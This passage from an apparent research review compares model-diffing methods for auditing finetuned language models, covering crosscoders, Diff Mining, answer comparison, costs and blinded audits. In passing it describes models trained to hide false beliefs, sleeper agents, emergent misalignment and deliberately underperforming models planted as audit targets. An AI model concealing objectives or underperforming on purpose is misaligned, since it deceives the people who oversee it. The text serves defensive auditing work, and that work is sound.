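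The test favours the difference SAE, which is trained to reconstruct the same quantity that the test uses. It also covers only one pair of small models. But the advantage is still relevant to an auditor of a finetuned model, who wants to know how it differs from the original. Dumas and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether crosscoders should be the default dictionary method for model diffing.

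An even simpler option is to keep the old version's SAE and look for features that are more active in the new version. A team at OpenAI used this to find features behind emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. When Dumas and colleagues tried the method on Gemma, they found features that were not interpretable. They offer several possible reasons, including that the base and chat versions may differ too much.

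### Comparing the scores for the next token

Methods that leave the activations alone are much cheaper. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores, or logits, that two versions give to every possible next token. For a text $x$ and a token $v$, the difference is

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{new}(x)-\ell^v_{old}(x)$$

At each position in a sample of ordinary web text, the method takes the 100 tokens whose scores have risen most, then counts how often each token appears among them. If finetuning has taught a model a lot about baking, the score for "cake" may rise slightly even in a text about football. The shift would be far too small to change what the model writes, but it shows up in the count.

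Kocher and colleagues tested this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from an auditing exercise. Its creators had trained it to believe 52 false claims about the preferences of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and then to hide these beliefs. One claim was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in another claim.

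This is impressive for a method that needs no training, but the result depends on knowing the claims in advance. Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a list of the 52 claims, and some of the matches are loose. For example, they match "math" to a claim that reward models score answers higher when they reassure the user that maths can be difficult. An auditor without the list would see "chocolate", "aluminum" and "Kotlin" and would still have to work out the claim behind each one. A useful control would count how many claims a list of random common nouns appears to match.

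Here too, the claims depend on the choice of text. A claim about colour words in Spanish answers appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text, and one about writing probabilities as odds appeared when they used maths problems.

In a separate test that is closer to a real audit, Kocher and colleagues gave an AI agent access to two versions of a model and asked it to work out what the finetuning was about. The agent did better with the list of tokens than without it. It also did better with the list than with the output of an earlier method based on average activation differences, even when ordinary text made up two thirds of the finetuning data. The comparison did not include a crosscoder, so it isn't known whether the list or a crosscoder would help an auditor more.

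### Comparing written answers

An outside auditor may have access only to the models' answers. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two methods that need only those answers. Both give the two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, then groups and summarises the ones that recur. In the second, a separate model with an SAE processes all the answers, and the method looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. This SAE describes the separate model's activations, so it reveals nothing about the internals of the two models being compared.

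The two methods did about equally well. Both found that the newer preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the version it was compared with. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The share with LaTeX math had risen from 5.2% to 11.1%. These changes are harmless but were previously undocumented, and finding them required no access to the weights.

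Kempf and colleagues also tested models with known changes. Both methods detected that a Qwen model finetuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, although this applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts. Both failed on a Gemma model finetuned to assume that the user is female, because the model never expressed the assumption in its answers to the test prompts. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, and they don't consider their methods ready to serve as a complete safety audit.

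Rare behaviour is a more general problem. If a model does something on one prompt in 10,000, there is only about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 prompts. A crosscoder may have an advantage here because a feature can be active when the model merely reads about a subject. Qwen's feature for Chinese politics, for example, is active on news about dissidents, so the crosscoder could learn it without anyone asking Qwen about Tiananmen Square. No one has yet tested this advantage by comparing the two approaches on the same pair of models.

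### What a comparison costs

For a pair of models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about 24 hours on three H100 GPUs to collect the activations, and about another 24 hours on one H100 to train each crosscoder. The first crosscoder therefore takes about 96 GPU-hours. More seeds can use the same activations and take about 24 GPU-hours each, so three seeds take about 144 in total. Storing 100 million pairs of activations with 4,096 numbers each takes about 1.6 terabytes at two bytes per number.

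Describing the features probably costs more than the training. Jiralerspong and Bricken used about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 for each comparison, or nearly four per feature. Assuming, for illustration, 1,000 tokens per query, $15 per million tokens and $3 per GPU-hour, the queries would cost $7,500 and the 96 GPU-hours of training would cost less than $300. An auditor interested in exclusive features could describe only the reserved tenth of the dictionary, which would take about 50,000 queries.

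Comparing checkpoints of small models takes less compute. Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoders for models with about a billion parameters took 6 to 12 hours on an A100, an older GPU. Diff Mining takes even less compute because it needs no training and, with its suggested settings, uses only 30 positions from each of 1,000 texts, or 30,000 positions, compared with 100 million for the crosscoder. It therefore makes sense to start with the methods that need little compute, as Kocher and colleagues recommend for theirs.

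These crosscoder costs are small for a company that trains large models, though they would be higher for its own models. A bigger model takes more computing power to run on 100 million tokens, and its wider activations need a bigger crosscoder. The scarcer resource is probably the time of people who can judge the results.

### False positives and misses

Jiralerspong and Bricken's preference for false positives over misses is reasonable as long as reviewers have time to check the flagged features. Suppose 10 of 5,000 candidate features reflect a real change in behaviour, and a first test passes 90% of the real ones and 5% of the others. That leaves 9 real features and about 250 false ones. A second test with the same error rates, if its errors are independent of the first, leaves about 8 real features and 12 false ones. That list is short enough to review, but it omits about two of the ten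 real changes.

The errors may not be independent, especially if one language model does all the judging. Using a different model or a person for the last rating would help.

Barez and colleagues warn that finetuning can rotate the direction of an existing feature, and that current dictionary methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. They advise treating every supposedly exclusive feature as a hypothesis until other tests confirm it.

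The number of misses is harder to estimate. Jiralerspong and Bricken call the method a high-recall screening tool, but they measured recall only in their toy model, where they knew all the exclusive concepts. In the Llama-Qwen comparison, the narrower pro-China features and the American exceptionalism feature each appeared in only two of three runs with different seeds, so a single run can easily miss such features. An audit that finds nothing alarming is therefore weak evidence that the new version is safe.

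### The missing blinded test

The best way to measure both kinds of error would be a blinded audit, in which the auditors do not know what has changed between two versions, or whether anything important has. No published audit of this kind seems to have used crosscoders on successive releases of a model. The political features were found by comparing Llama and Qwen, which are unrelated models, and in the sleeper-agent studies the researchers were looking for behaviour they already knew about.

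Blinded exercises with other methods show how hard the task can be. Kocher and colleagues describe one in which teams had to uncover the hidden objective of the model with 52 false beliefs. Not every team succeeded, even after tens of hours of work. In another, auditors had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on certain tasks, and they classified only one correctly.

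A similar exercise for crosscoders could use 20 pairs of successive versions. Every new version would get the usual harmless updates, and in ten of them someone outside the audit teams would also train in an unwanted trait. One team would use a crosscoder, and another would spend the same number of hours using methods that need less compute, such as Diff Mining and a comparison of answers. The pairs without a planted trait would show how often each team raises a false alarm. Including some new versions trained from scratch would test the crosscoder where the fewest other methods are available, though planting a trait in those would cost more.
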